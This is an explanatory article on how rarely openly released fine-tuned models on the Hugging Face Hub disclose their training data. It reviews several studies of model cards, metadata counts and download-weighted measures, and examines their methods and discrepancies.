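# Undisclosed training data in openly released fine-tuned models

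## What a fine-tuned model's page says about its training data

A fine-tuned model is an existing AI model, called the base model, that someone has trained further on additional data. Companies and research groups make the original base models by pretraining, in which a program adjusts a network's parameters, or weights, until the network predicts a very large body of text well. Few organisations attempt this because it takes so much computing power. Fine-tuning takes far less, so one person can download a base model and train it on a few thousand sample conversations or on pairs of answers with the better one marked, or use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards outputs that pass some test. Some people adjust all the weights, while others add a small set of new ones, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. The additional data largely determines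 how the new model differs from the old one, so anyone judging what a fine-tuned model is good for, or whether its test scores mean much, has reason to ask what data it was trained on.

Developers usually publish such models on the Hub, a public site run by the company Hugging Face for sharing models and datasets. In the autumn of 2026 it held more than 3 million public models and 1 million datasets, and users had added about 2 million repositories (project folders, each with its own page) in the first ten months of the year. These figures come from Hugging Face's autumn report, summarised in the Chinese press by 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). For 2025, Hugging Face (2026) reported a little over 2 million models and 500,000 datasets.

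A large share of these models descend from a few base models. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 170,000 derivatives on the Hub. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) traces 52,227 language models, as of March 2024, to 299 base models, the top fifteen of which account for about 86% of the releases. The paper counts only unmodified originals as base models, but on the Hub the term covers whatever model the uploader started from, which may itself be someone else's fine-tuned model.

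### The model card and the dataset field

Each model on the Hub can have a model card, a README page that describes it. The idea goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper by Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, which Hugging Face credits in its software. The card has two parts. Most of it is free text, in which the uploader may write as much or as little as they like. Above the text sits a short block of metadata in a fixed format that software can read. An invented example:

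```
---
language: en
license: apache-2.0
base_model: example-lab/base-7b
datasets:
- example-user/support-conversations
---
```

The last two lines before the closing dashes are the dataset field. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site displays the datasets on the model's page and lets visitors filter models by them. The Hub uses the base-model field to infer how the new model relates to the old one, and classifies the relation as one of four types. A "finetune" and an "adapter" both involve further training. A "merge" combines the weights of several models, and a "quantized" model is the same model with its numbers stored less precisely to save memory. Merging and quantizing normally need no new training data, so an empty dataset field on a quantized copy may not mean that any data went undisclosed. Visitors could not always tell which type of model they were looking at.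 Ajibode and colleagues searched model names, tags and configuration files for words indicating the type of modification, and found none for 71% of the models.

Laws in the European Union and California now require more from some developers, but disclosure on the Hub is voluntary. Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions* says that including training information is "up to the person who uploaded the model". *Building a model card*, also from Hugging Face, uses the example of camembert-base, a French language model whose metadata lists a dataset named oscar. The Hub reads that line and labels the model as trained on Oscar, without comparing the entry with the training run. Such a comparison would be hard to arrange, since the run usually took place on a machine that Hugging Face does not control. An uploader could list only one of five datasets, or a dataset they never used, and the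 page would look the same as an accurate one.

### From nothing to the exact data

Cards differ in how far they take a reader towards the data. Ajibode and colleagues quote several that make the steps easy to see.

| Level | What the reader gets | Example on the Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No information on training data | chihoonlee10/T3Q-Merge-SOLAR12 |
| Vague description | Word that training took place, on something | A version of bert-base-uncased, fine-tuned "on an unknown dataset" |
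| Named | A title to search for | saicharan8/telugu-summarization-umt5-small, fine-tuned on a "Telugu-News Article Summaries Dataset" |
| Linked | A working link to a dataset | Salesforce/codegen2-16B, with a link to a version of the Stack, a collection of source code |
| Available | The exact data | rhaymison/cuscuz-7b, whose dataset field lists rhaymison/questions_answers_geo_nord |

Several datasets can share a name, as Ajibode and colleagues point out, so readers also need the source to know which one the developer used. Someone who wants to inspect the Telugu summaries has to guess where to look, and may not find them if the collection was never uploaded to the Hub.

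A link can fall short too. The codegen2-16B card states that the developers trained on the "stricter permissive subset" of the deduplicated Stack, meaning roughly the code whose licences allow free reuse. The link leads to the deduplicated Stack as a whole. A reader therefore knows the larger collection that the data came from and still has to reconstruct the selection, with no assurance of arriving at the same files. (CodeGen2 is a pretrained model and not a fine-tuned one, but the difficulty is the same for both.)

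The dataset listed for cuscuz-7b is in the uploader's own account, where a visitor can open it. This is about the best disclosure a card can give, and it holds only while the dataset stays public and unchanged. Some repositories do disappear; 95 of the 52,227 models became inaccessible during the study. Even a visitor who downloads the full dataset cannot tell from any card whether the developer also used other data.

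T3Q-Merge-SOLAR12 has an empty card. Its name suggests that it is a merge, in which case its maker may have added no training data. Its behaviour still comes from the data used to train the merged models, and the card gives no information about that data either.

### The "unknown dataset"

Two members of the Ajibode team independently sorted 379 model cards by how much they disclosed about training data, and disagreed on only one. That card described its model as "a fine-tuned version of bert-base-uncased on an unknown dataset", and one of the two readers had taken "Unknown" to be the dataset's name.

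A program almost certainly wrote that sentence. People who fine-tune a model have the data in front of them, so it would be odd for them to call it unknown. Hugging Face's training library, transformers, has a function that drafts a model card for the developer, as a change to the library's code shows (SemanticDiff's *Add documentation of Trainer.create_model_card*). Ajibode and colleagues do not trace the sentence to this function, but the wording looks like a template with one slot for the base model and one for the dataset. A programmer would likely fill the second slot with "an unknown dataset" when the function receives no dataset name.

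This can produce an omission that nobody intended. Suppose a student has 5,000 labelled film reviews in a spreadsheet. She loads the file, converts the text into numbers and passes the numbers to the training program. When the run ends, the function drafts a card from the information the program holds. That includes the test scores and the name of the base model, which she needed to download it, but no name for the data. She uploads the folder with the card in it, and her page now describes the dataset as unknown, although she could easily have named it. To correct the page, she would have to notice a sentence that she did not write and may never read.

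This makes it harder to infer motive from the cards, because a visitor cannot distinguish the student's page from that of a company that left the argument blank on purpose. The problem may grow as fewer people write their own pages. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub, according to 凤凰网科技. It is unclear whether agents fill in the dataset field more or less carefully than people do.

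### Two layers of data

Even a perfect model card for a fine-tuned model covers only the data used in that fine-tuning. The model also depends on the base model's pretraining data, which someone else chose and which is usually far larger. If the base model was itself fine-tuned, the model also depends on the data from each earlier round of fine-tuning.

A fine-tuned model's base model is normally easy to identify. Ajibode and colleagues report that 98% of the models they studied came with a configuration file that identifies it. Finding out what data the base model was trained on is harder. In *What Carries Forward?*, an October 2026 audit, Islam and Zaman applied 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scheme for scoring how much AI developers disclose, to the pretraining documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families. The 27 open-weight releases,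 those whose weights anyone can download but whose data and code mostly stay private, met 5.19 criteria on average. The 14 releases that also came with substantial access to training code and data, or to the information needed to reproduce them, met an average of 16.07. The best open-weight release met 10 criteria, fewer than the 14 met by the worst of the others.

Islam and Zaman acknowledge that some of that gap follows from the method, since access to data and code helped decide both the grouping and the score. The sample also covered only a selection of models. A language model did the first round of scoring, and both researchers then checked all of it, but the second worked from the first researcher's records instead of scoring from scratch. These limits matter little here because the results on individual criteria are so lopsided. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of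 the pretraining corpus, five explained how the developer acquired it, and one met the criterion on identifying public datasets. None gave an adequate breakdown by subject area or released enough for an outsider to replicate the data.

Newer releases are not reliably better. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in the same family 24 times and found that scores fell in 11 comparisons and rose in six. The first report on Llama, Meta's model family, named its data sources and the share of each, but the later Llama reports that Islam and Zaman examined contain no equivalent. Someone who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 can therefore publish every example they added, but only Meta can disclose the rest of the training data.

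Documentation of a base model's training data also does not cover the data later used to fine-tune it. The two latest releases of OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 17 out of 24, among the highest in the sample. If somebody fine-tunes OLMo on private chat logs and publishes the result without describing them, the pretraining data is well documented but the fine-tuning data is not. Islam and Zaman write that accounts of later tuning "cannot substitute for an account of base-model pretraining". The converse is also true, in both cases because different people chose different data at different times.

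Islam and Zaman cite 2024 experiments by Longpre and colleagues, which found that the age, composition and filtering of pretraining data affect a model's performance and that some of these effects persist after fine-tuning. If a model's page discloses only the fine-tuning data, readers can learn what the uploader added but not everything the model was trained on.

### Open weights and open source

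The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also publishes an Open Source AI Definition, which requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system. To secure those freedoms, developers must release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must describe any data they cannot lawfully share, but do not have to release it. People often call any downloadable model open source, but an open-weight model meets the requirement on weights and may meet none of the others. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* distinguishes the two categories and cautions that a publicly available model is not necessarily open in a meaningful sense.

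Few prominent models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe the definition requires. (The chart beside this finding lists ten criteria from the Initiative's older definition for software, which has no requirement about training data, so it is a poor guide to the newer one.) Some releases do come with a fuller account of their data, including a Swiss national model that Mozilla describes and the fourteen in Islam and Zaman's second group.

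On a plain reading of the definition, a fine-tuned model built on an undocumented base model cannot qualify as open source, however thoroughly its maker documented the fine-tuning, because a skilled person could not rebuild the base. The licence line in a metadata block, such as "apache-2.0" in the example above, covers what people may do with the files and gives no information about the training data.

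### Why uploaders leave the data out

Uploaders who don't disclose their training data seldom explain why, so the reason is usually unknown. Possible motives range from innocent to self-serving.

Habit and lack of effort are the best-supported explanations, though the evidence is circumstantial. It includes the "unknown dataset" sentence and an account called 080-ai, found by Ajibode and colleagues. The account published one model with its training dataset specified but no model card, and another with a model card but no details of the dataset. A deliberate policy of secrecy would be unlikely to produce that pattern. A thorough card also takes work. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* advises getting input from a developer, someone who can analyse the technology's effects on society, and a project organiser. One person may fill all three roles, but a hobbyist probably fills only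 the developer's.

There is also some support for privacy and licensing as reasons not to disclose training data. Hugging Face lets users keep datasets private and mentions both as grounds for doing so. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' letters cannot publish the letters, and a firm that has bought a collection of news articles may have no right to pass them on. These reasons are legitimate in general, but this evidence does not show how many uploaders have them. They also justify less than they may appear to, because a duty to keep records confidential seldom prevents anyone from writing that the data consisted of 40,000 discharge letters from one hospital.

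The remaining explanations are plausible but conjectural. A developer who trained on pirated books has an obvious interest in not naming them, because the dataset's title could be used as evidence in a copyright claim. Several commercial AI companies' terms of service also restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models (distillation), and a developer who did this anyway would be documenting a breach of contract by filling in the dataset field. Developers may also have competitive reasons. When tens of thousands of models share a few hundred base models, the additional data is much of what distinguishes them, and a company that paid for good data may not want to give it to rivals who start from the same weights.

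## How many model pages name a training dataset

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found a machine-readable entry for a training dataset in 38,542 (39.4%) of the 97,940 public models on the Hub with more than 100 downloads. Models above that threshold made up about 3% of the 2,942,466 public models on the Hub at the time.

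Licence entries were much more common, at 73%. There were 40,120 models with a licence but no dataset, and only 7,022 with a dataset but no licence. Both entries are short lines in the same block of metadata, so adding the second takes little extra work. This is weak evidence against the idea that uploaders leave out the data merely because documentation is tedious. Choosing a licence usually means picking a standard one, while a useful dataset entry may require uploading the dataset.

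The share also varies a good deal with what a model is for. Erfan and colleagues give counts for five tasks, from which these percentages follow:

| Task | Models in the sample | With a dataset entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 82,591 | 38% |
| Text from images and text | 3,090 | 33% |
| Images from text | 1,648 | 20% |
| Text classification | 1,266 | 57% |
| Image classification | 1,082 | 84% |

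Text generation makes up 84% of the sample, so the overall figure mostly reflects language models. Pages for image classifiers often name a dataset, probably because many of these models are trained on a few well-known labelled collections. Someone who adapts an image generator may have trained it on thirty drawings in one style, a collection that may never have had a name.

Academic habits seem to matter too. Of the pages that cite a research paper, 65% had a dataset entry, against 35% of the rest. The pages for 18,667 models, nearly a fifth of the sample, listed no licence, dataset or paper, although each model had more than 100 downloads.

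None of these figures covers fine-tuned models alone, because the sample also includes base models and quantized copies. Someone who makes a quantized copy may carry the dataset line over from the original page or leave it blank.

### What the bill-of-materials generator picks up

Erfan and colleagues got the dataset entries by running every model through a program, rather than taking them straight from the Hub. The program writes an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components, including its datasets and base model. The idea comes from ordinary software, where companies use such lists to check quickly whether a product contains a faulty or wrongly licensed part. The program comes from the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a software security non-profit.

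The generator uses a model's identifier to fetch the public material in its repository (metadata, card text, licence, configuration and links). It sorts what it recognises into the fields of CycloneDX, a standard format for bills of materials, and scores the result out of 100. For each of five categories, it divides the number of fields present by the number possible and multiplies by the category's weight. Model-card fields are worth up to 30 points, external links 10, and the other three categories 20 each. For example, a model with three out of ten model-card fields would get 9 of the 30 points. The generator then deducts a percentage if too many important fields are missing.

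The totals have a mean of 54.3 and range only from 46.6 to 68.7, partly because some points do not depend on the uploader. One of the 20-point categories covers items such as the bill's format and serial number, which any valid file contains, and all 97,940 models got full marks for it. A total of 54 therefore does not mean that the uploader documented half of what they should have.

The average coverage of model-card fields was only 19.5%, but this figure is hard to interpret. Seven of the fields were empty for every model, including intended use, ethical considerations and information about training. The generator probably does not extract these items from the free text of a card, since it is unlikely that nobody wrote down what any of these 97,940 models was for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in its extraction may affect which fields appear. They inspected 100 of the bills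 by hand, but compared them with the generator's own score reports rather than the model pages, so the inspection could not have caught anything the generator had missed.

Nearly every bill contained a description, but only 211, or 0.2%, had one with anything beyond placeholder text.

The 39.4% figure for datasets is more trustworthy than the 19.5% figure because the Hub has a dedicated line for datasets that a program can read. It is also higher than the study's figures for training settings, which appeared in 25% of the bills, technical limitations (17%) and safety risk assessments (10%). But it probably leaves out most datasets that uploaders mention only in prose. If the generator found no information about training in the text of any card, it is unlikely to have found many dataset names there.

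### Reading the cards as well as the metadata

Ajibode and colleagues avoided this problem by reading some of the cards themselves. Their data date from March 2024, and the Hub has changed a lot since then. Erfan and colleagues counted more than 1.1 million new model repositories in 2025 alone. The Ajibode study is still the most informative on fine-tuned models, because nearly every model in it derives from an identifiable base model.

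The researchers began with 196,211 language models and discarded 143,184, mostly because they could not identify a base model, and in about 1,500 cases because the owner had to approve access. They then dropped another 800 whose size they could not determine. The remaining 52,227 all had an identifiable base model, so language models on the Hub as a whole may well have been worse documented.

A script found a metadata block for 33,964 models, of which 8,157 (24%) listed a dataset in that block. Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 379 cards from the other 25,807 models, with no more than one per owner. Of the sampled cards, 12% named a dataset somewhere in the text and 2% linked to one.

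Combining the two steps gives a better estimate than either does alone:

- Dataset in the metadata: 8,157 pages.
- Dataset only in the text: 12% of 25,807, or about 3,100 pages.
- Total: about 11,250 pages.
- Share of the 33,964 pages with metadata: 33%.
- Share of all 52,227 pages: 21.5%.

The 21.5% figure is a minimum because it assumes that the 18,263 pages without metadata named no training dataset. This is probably right for most of them, since the researchers counted about a third of the 52,227 models as having no model card. However, the script reported a missing card with a message that it had found no metadata block, so it could have counted a card written in plain prose, without that block, as missing.

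With a sample of 379, sampling error alone would put the 33% anywhere between about 31% and 36%. The limit of one card per owner also distorts the estimate, because a person who uploaded 300 undocumented models had no more weight than a person who uploaded one. If prolific uploaders document less, the true share of pages that name a training dataset is lower than the estimate.

Fewer pages linked to a dataset than named one. The datasets that the script found in the metadata were all on the Hub, so a reader could in principle click through to them. Adding the 2% of cards with a link in the text, about 500 pages, brings the number of pages with links to roughly 8,700, or 17% of the collection, assuming every link works.

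### The figure for fine-tuned models

Ajibode and colleagues also broke down the dataset entries by how each model was made. They found an entry for 22.3% of fine-tuned models, 16.4% of quantized copies and 32.9% of distilled models, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

The 22.3% figure is the closest these studies come to a direct answer for fine-tuned models, but it is based on rather few of them. As noted in the previous section, about 71% of the models had no indication of how they were derived. Of the 15,287 that did, 29.6%, or about 4,500, were fine-tuned. That is less than a tenth of the collection, and these models were counted as fine-tuned only because a name or tag included a word such as "finetuned" or "ft".

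Models labelled as fine-tuned may not resemble the unlabelled ones. More than half of the labelled models descend from BERT or DistilBERT, two older and fairly small language models that people mostly adapt for jobs like sorting reviews into positive and negative. People who fine-tune large chat models on conversations work with different data and may have different reasons for not disclosing it. People who label the method may also be more careful about labelling the data, in which case including the unlabelled majority would lower the figure. However, fine-tuned models were the least likely of the four types to have a model card (69%, against 75% for quantized models), so the labelled group was not especially well documented.

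The paper's summary figures do not all agree, so anyone quoting them should check them against its counts. The introduction states that 15.6% of releases included training-data information, which is 8,157 out of 52,227. The results section gives 24%, which is the same 8,157 out of the 33,964 pages with metadata. A summary box gives the share without a dataset as 76%, or 43,453 models. But 76% of the pages with metadata is 25,807 models, and 44,070 models in the whole collection have no dataset entry, so 43,453 matches neither count.

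### Popular pages and all pages

The share of model pages that name a training dataset depends heavily on which pages one counts. In an earlier study, *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024) retrieved the records of all 159,132 models on the Hub in February 2023. They found a dataset tag, the Hub's machine-readable label for a dataset, on 22,572 of them, or 14%. At least half of the 159,132 models had no recorded downloads, and three quarters had five or fewer, so the 14% mostly describes pages that hardly anyone used.

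The researchers then read 389 cards, taking the most downloaded models for each type of task, and found that 226 (58%) gave some information about training datasets, although the paper's own summary gives 61%. Only 143 of the 226 used the dataset tag, so an automatic count of the same cards would have come to 37%. The increase from 14% to 37% therefore comes from choosing popular models, and the increase from 37% to 58% comes from reading the text.

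For popular models, a metadata count missed more than a third of the pages that disclosed something. Ajibode and colleagues' sample suggests a similar proportion for a broader set, since about 3,100 of their estimated 11,250 disclosing pages, or 28%, did so only in the text. Scaling up Erfan and colleagues' 39.4% to account for such pages would give about 55% to 62%. I would treat that range as only a guess, since uploaders' habits may have changed since 2024 and the generator may already pick up some datasets from the text.

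The sample of 389 included 62 reinforcement-learning models, and none of their cards named a dataset. Such a model typically learns in a simulated environment, so there may be no dataset to name. Of the 62, 56 had a link to a code repository containing environments for training such models. Excluding this group raises the share of cards with dataset information from 58% to 69%.

Of the 226 cards, 125 mention datasets on the Hub, 75 give external links, and 72 give names or descriptions without a link, with some cards counted more than once. Even when a card gives dataset information, a reader may not be able to get the data. The card for gpt2-medium mentions WebText, 40 gigabytes of text that its makers never released. The model finiteautomata/bertweet-base-sentiment-analysis is a version of BERT fine-tuned on tweets, and its makers can no longer share tweet collections.

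Vague disclosures are also harder to count. Two people judged each card independently, and Pepe and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The score was 0.93 for datasets on the Hub, 0.75 for external links and 0.71 for mentions without a link. The two later resolved their disagreements, but another pair might have resolved some differently.

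### Whether disclosure has improved

A reader who saw only the headline figures, 14% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, might conclude that disclosure had nearly tripled. The studies do not support that. One more count helps to show why. Schölzel (2024), in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, a personal research project, examined the history of every repository with at least three likes up to September 2023, leaving out one very prolific uploader of quantized models. About 30% had training data in the metadata. Set side by side, the metadata counts look like this:

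| Study | Data from | Pages counted | Dataset in the metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepe and colleagues | February 2023 | All 159,132 models | 14% |
| Pepe and colleagues | February 2023 | 389 of the most downloaded models | 37% |
| Schölzel | September 2023 | Repositories with at least three likes | About 30% |
| Ajibode and colleagues | March 2024 | 52,227 language models with an identifiable base | 15.6% |
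| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads | 39.4% |

About 15% of model pages named a training dataset in the two broad samples, compared with 30% to 39% in the three samples of popular models. Popularity accounts for most of this variation, leaving little that the passage of time could explain. There is no equivalent of the 14% figure for today's Hub. Erfan and colleagues collected dataset metadata for all 2.9 million records, but they reported coverage only for the 3% with more than 100 downloads.

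Schölzel's project followed the same kind of page over several years and found that the share naming a training dataset fell from 40% in 2021 and 2022 to about 30% in 2023. He also looked at a few repositories and found that their cards changed little once the owner had finished a first version. If that holds generally, the share fell because new pages had less documentation, not because owners deleted entries, and pages that start without a dataset entry tend to stay that way. The Hub was growing quickly in those years, and newcomers may have been less used to academic conventions, though Schölzel does not test this. *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2026), a later longitudinal study by the group behind the 159,132-model count, also covers terms of use.

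The table omits two other well-known studies because they concern documentation in general. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Oreamuno et al., 2023) found that 39.6% of models on the Hub had documentation. This is almost identical to Erfan and colleagues' 39.4% only by coincidence, since a model can have a card that names no dataset. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) studied existing cards, so it can show what people write in them but not how many models have none.

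Oreamuno and colleagues found that only 28.5% of the datasets on the Hub had documentation. A visitor who followed a dataset link from a model page in 2023 could easily have reached a second page that didn't explain where the data came from.

### Errors in both directions

Metadata counts understate disclosure when the training data is identified outside the metadata, such as in the text of the card, the model's name or a research paper. Ajibode and colleagues give howey/electra-large-qqp and msintaha/gpt2-finetuned-rocstories as examples of models with no card. QQP usually stands for Quora Question Pairs, a collection of questions from the website Quora, and ROCStories is a collection of very short stories. Someone who knows the field could make a good guess at the training data from either name, but a metadata count would record nothing for either model. When the researchers sorted the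 parts of 384 model names into types, dataset names were one of the twelve types they found. An uploader may also cite a paper that describes the data and see no need to repeat the description.

The counts also include reinforcement-learning agents, merges and quantized copies, many of which have no new training dataset to name. Among the models whose type Ajibode and colleagues could identify, 69% were quantized, so including them could change a Hub-wide percentage substantially. A fairer measure would exclude models made without new training data, but no one can do that reliably while most pages don't indicate how the model was made.

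Other errors make disclosure look better than it is. The dataset field is a plain list that doesn't show at which stage of training the developer used each entry. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on private customer emails and copies the base model's metadata to the new page. A program would count that page as disclosing its training data because it lists the base model's datasets, even though it never mentions the emails. None of the studies measured how often this happens.

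A program that searched for the word "dataset" would wrongly count the automatic "unknown dataset" sentence as a disclosure. One of Ajibode and colleagues' human readers made the same mistake.

Some model pages name a training dataset too ambiguously to identify it. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, when they tried to map how 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets on the Hub depend on one another. To link a model to a dataset, a program has to work out which dataset the model's page refers to, and ambiguous references were among the documentation failures that made this difficult. A count of filled-in fields misses the problem because it includes ambiguous names. Stalnaker and colleagues note that uploaders mostly write cards by hand, which makes mistakes likely,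 and recommend that model-sharing sites automatically check entries for inconsistencies. Such a check could catch a name that matches no dataset.

None of these studies compared a dataset entry with the data used in a training run. Pepe and colleagues and Ajibode and colleagues tested whether two people would read a card the same way, and Erfan and colleagues tested whether their records matched the generator's reports. The percentages therefore measure how often uploaders name a dataset, and the share who do so accurately and completely can only be lower. Entries are more likely to be incomplete than invented, because leaving a dataset out takes no effort. At least three quarters of the models with a dataset tag in 2023 listed a single dataset. By contrast, all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular model that turns sentences into numbers for comparison, drew on 49 datasets, 26 on the Hub and 23 elsewhere,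 and its card documents them all. Many of the single entries are no doubt complete, because plenty of people fine-tune on one dataset, but a count does not distinguish them from entries that name only one of several.

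## How much downloading goes to models with undisclosed data

Counting model pages gives a model with 101 downloads as much weight as one with 100 million, so weighting models by downloads gives a better idea of how often people get a model with undisclosed training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) did this with Hugging Face's internal logs and found that 43.1% of downloads in 2025 went to models with no information about their training data, up from 9.8% in the years to 2022.

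### Measuring disclosure by downloads

The logs cover weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, to keep programs that fetch the same file every few minutes from dominating the totals. The researchers dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads overall, leaving 851,000 of the 1.88 million public models. These accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

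The researchers could not read the documentation of all 851,000 models, so they listed the 200 most downloaded in each of 265 weeks. Many models stayed near the top for months, so the lists contain only 2,875 different models, which account for 49.6% of downloads. The figures describe popular models. If developers of less popular models disclose training data less often, as the page counts suggest, the rate of non-disclosure across all downloads is higher than 43.1%.

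Four paid annotators with a background in computer science looked for each model's training data in its card and any associated paper, and could consult other sources such as a code repository. They could thus credit disclosures that a search of the metadata would miss. They chose between four labels:

- **Not disclosed:** no information on the datasets at all.
- **Partially disclosed:** a general description, such as "web data".
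- **Disclosed but unavailable:** a detailed list of sources that are proprietary.
- **Disclosed and available:** named datasets, with all the main ones public.

The results, as shares of downloads, were:

| Label | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| Partially disclosed | 8.8% | 16.9% | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
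| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |

The "partially disclosed" row is 100% minus the other three rows. The paper's table omits that label, probably because it lists only attributes that changed by a statistically significant amount. In 2025, 17.1% of downloads went to models whose documentation gave some information about the data but not enough to find all of it.

The paper's discussion section mistakenly describes the fall from 79.3% to 39% as a fall in models disclosing "any information about training data". Those figures count only models whose main datasets are public. The share disclosing any information fell from 90.2% to 56.9%.

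### Why the undisclosed share rose

The rise may reflect a large change in the mix of popular models rather than greater secrecy among individual developers. The largest jump in non-disclosure, 13.6 points, came in 2023. That year, image generators rose from 0.3% to 27.9% of downloads, and the share going to models from individual users doubled to 34%. Much of this activity was in small adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each reproducing an artistic style. Of the five model types in Erfan and colleagues' count, image generators were the least likely to have a named dataset.

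During the 2025 rise, individual users' share of downloads hardly changed, but the share going to decoder-only language models, the design behind most chatbots, rose from 10.2% to 20.8%. Islam and Zaman's audit found that developers of such models often give little information about their pretraining data. These explanations fit the figures, but Longpre and colleagues do not break disclosure down by type of model or developer, so the figures cannot confirm them.

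The method could also explain part of the trend. The annotators read each model's documentation as it stood during annotation, so a model downloaded in 2021 is recorded as naming a dataset even if its owner only added the name in 2024. Models their owners have since deleted are missing. Both effects could make the early years look better than they were. The first is probably small, given Schölzel's observation that model cards change little after the owner finishes a first version.

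### The rule for derived models

For a model derived from another, the annotators considered only the data used to derive it. This suits a study of fine-tuning, because a developer who fine-tunes BERT on private emails gets no credit for BERT's public pretraining data. But the rule is generous to a developer who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 on a public dataset, who can get the "disclosed and available" label even though Meta's account of the pretraining data has gaps.

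In an example in appendix D.7, the instructions tell annotators to label a model "not disclosed" if it derives from bert-base-uncased and its documentation mentions no additional data. That is reasonable if somebody trained the model further. But the instructions also count quantized and merged models as derived, and a person who quantizes a model normally has no new dataset to mention. Read literally, the rule puts a quantized copy under "not disclosed" even when the original has a complete and public list of datasets.

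It is unclear how often the annotators did this. Uploaders sometimes copy the original model's card, including its list of datasets, and an annotator might have accepted that. A few quantized copies are made using some data, because certain methods run sample text through the model to decide how to round its weights. Longpre and colleagues do not report the disclosure labels of quantized models separately.

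### How much quantized copies could explain

The figures in the paper's table are enough to set a limit on the effect. The calculation below uses them but is not one of the paper's findings.

- "Not disclosed" rose from 31.6% of downloads in 2024 to 43.1% in 2025, or 11.5 points.
- Quantized models rose from 3.8% to 12.2%, or 8.4 points.

If the annotators labelled every quantized copy "not disclosed", the growth in such copies would account for 8.4 points of the 11.5-point rise, or nearly three quarters. If they labelled half the copies that way, the growth would account for 4.2 points. At least 3.1 points of the rise must have some other cause.

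This assumes that annotators treated quantized copies from both years the same way. Leaving those copies out removes the need for the assumption. Among the remaining downloads, the undisclosed share was at most 32.8% in 2024 (31.6 out of 96.2, if none of the quantized copies were labeled "not disclosed") and at least 35.2% in 2025 (30.9 out of 87.8, if all of them were). The undisclosed share therefore rose, but possibly by only a little over two points.

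Quantization explains a smaller share of the increase over the longer period. Quantized copies had 0.0% of downloads up to 2022, so they can explain at most 12.2 points of the 33.3-point rise since then. Merged models, which also need no new training data, can explain another 1.3 points. That leaves about 20 points, so copying does not explain most of the increase since 2022, although the 2025 increase is weak evidence of growing secrecy.

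These limits could be somewhat too tight because some uploaders convert models to another file format so that they run in a particular program, which, like quantizing, involves no new data. Three accounts that specialise in repackaging (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. It is unclear how many of those downloads were of models that had only been converted.

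The 12.2% is also somewhat uncertain. Annotators could give one model several training methods, yet the shares in a chart of those methods in the paper's later version add up to 100%. The chart therefore seems to show shares of labels rather than of downloads. If the table did the same, quantized models' true share of downloads would be higher. The calculation follows the table's caption, which describes the figures as percentages of downloads.

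A better measure would give each quantized copy the label of the model it was made from. Longpre and colleagues do something similar when they calculate market shares, crediting downloads of a derived model to its original base. A disclosure measure would have to trace each copy only as far as the most recent model that somebody had trained. Otherwise, a quantized copy of a fine-tuned Llama would get Llama's label, and the count would leave out the fine-tuning data.

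### What the later version changed

A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, submitted to the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, has the same disclosure and quantization figures and the same rule for derived models, which is now in appendix E.7. An expert reviewed about 10% of the annotators' labels and found that each type of label was at least 90% accurate. Errors of up to 10% could matter for a single year's figure, but they would have to become increasingly biased in one direction to produce a steady rise over four periods.

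The new version is more careful about what the figures mean. The first version stated that in 2025, for the first time, downloads of open-weight models without disclosed training data exceeded those of "truly open source models". The second refers only to models that meet the Open Source Initiative's criterion on documenting training data. Even that is approximate, because a developer can meet the criterion without releasing the data, as some in the "disclosed but unavailable" group may have done. With only 2.9% of downloads in that group, the comparison is close: 43.1% undisclosed against at most 42.7% documented in enough detail. (The 14.2% with only a general description would not qualify, and counting them with the undisclosed makes the gap much wider.)

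The revision also corrects the mistaken phrase "any information" and includes a caveat that the trends apply to heavily used models, not to the Hub as a whole.

### A few models get most of the downloads

Heavily used models are a very small fraction of the Hub. Hugging Face (2026) announced its *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations* on 14 August. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese financial news article about the report, 1.5% of model repositories received 99.2% of downloads. The Hub had 2.96 million public models at the time, so 1.5% is about 44,000. Another 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Most of the Hub's undocumented pages therefore belong to models that hardly anyone uses.

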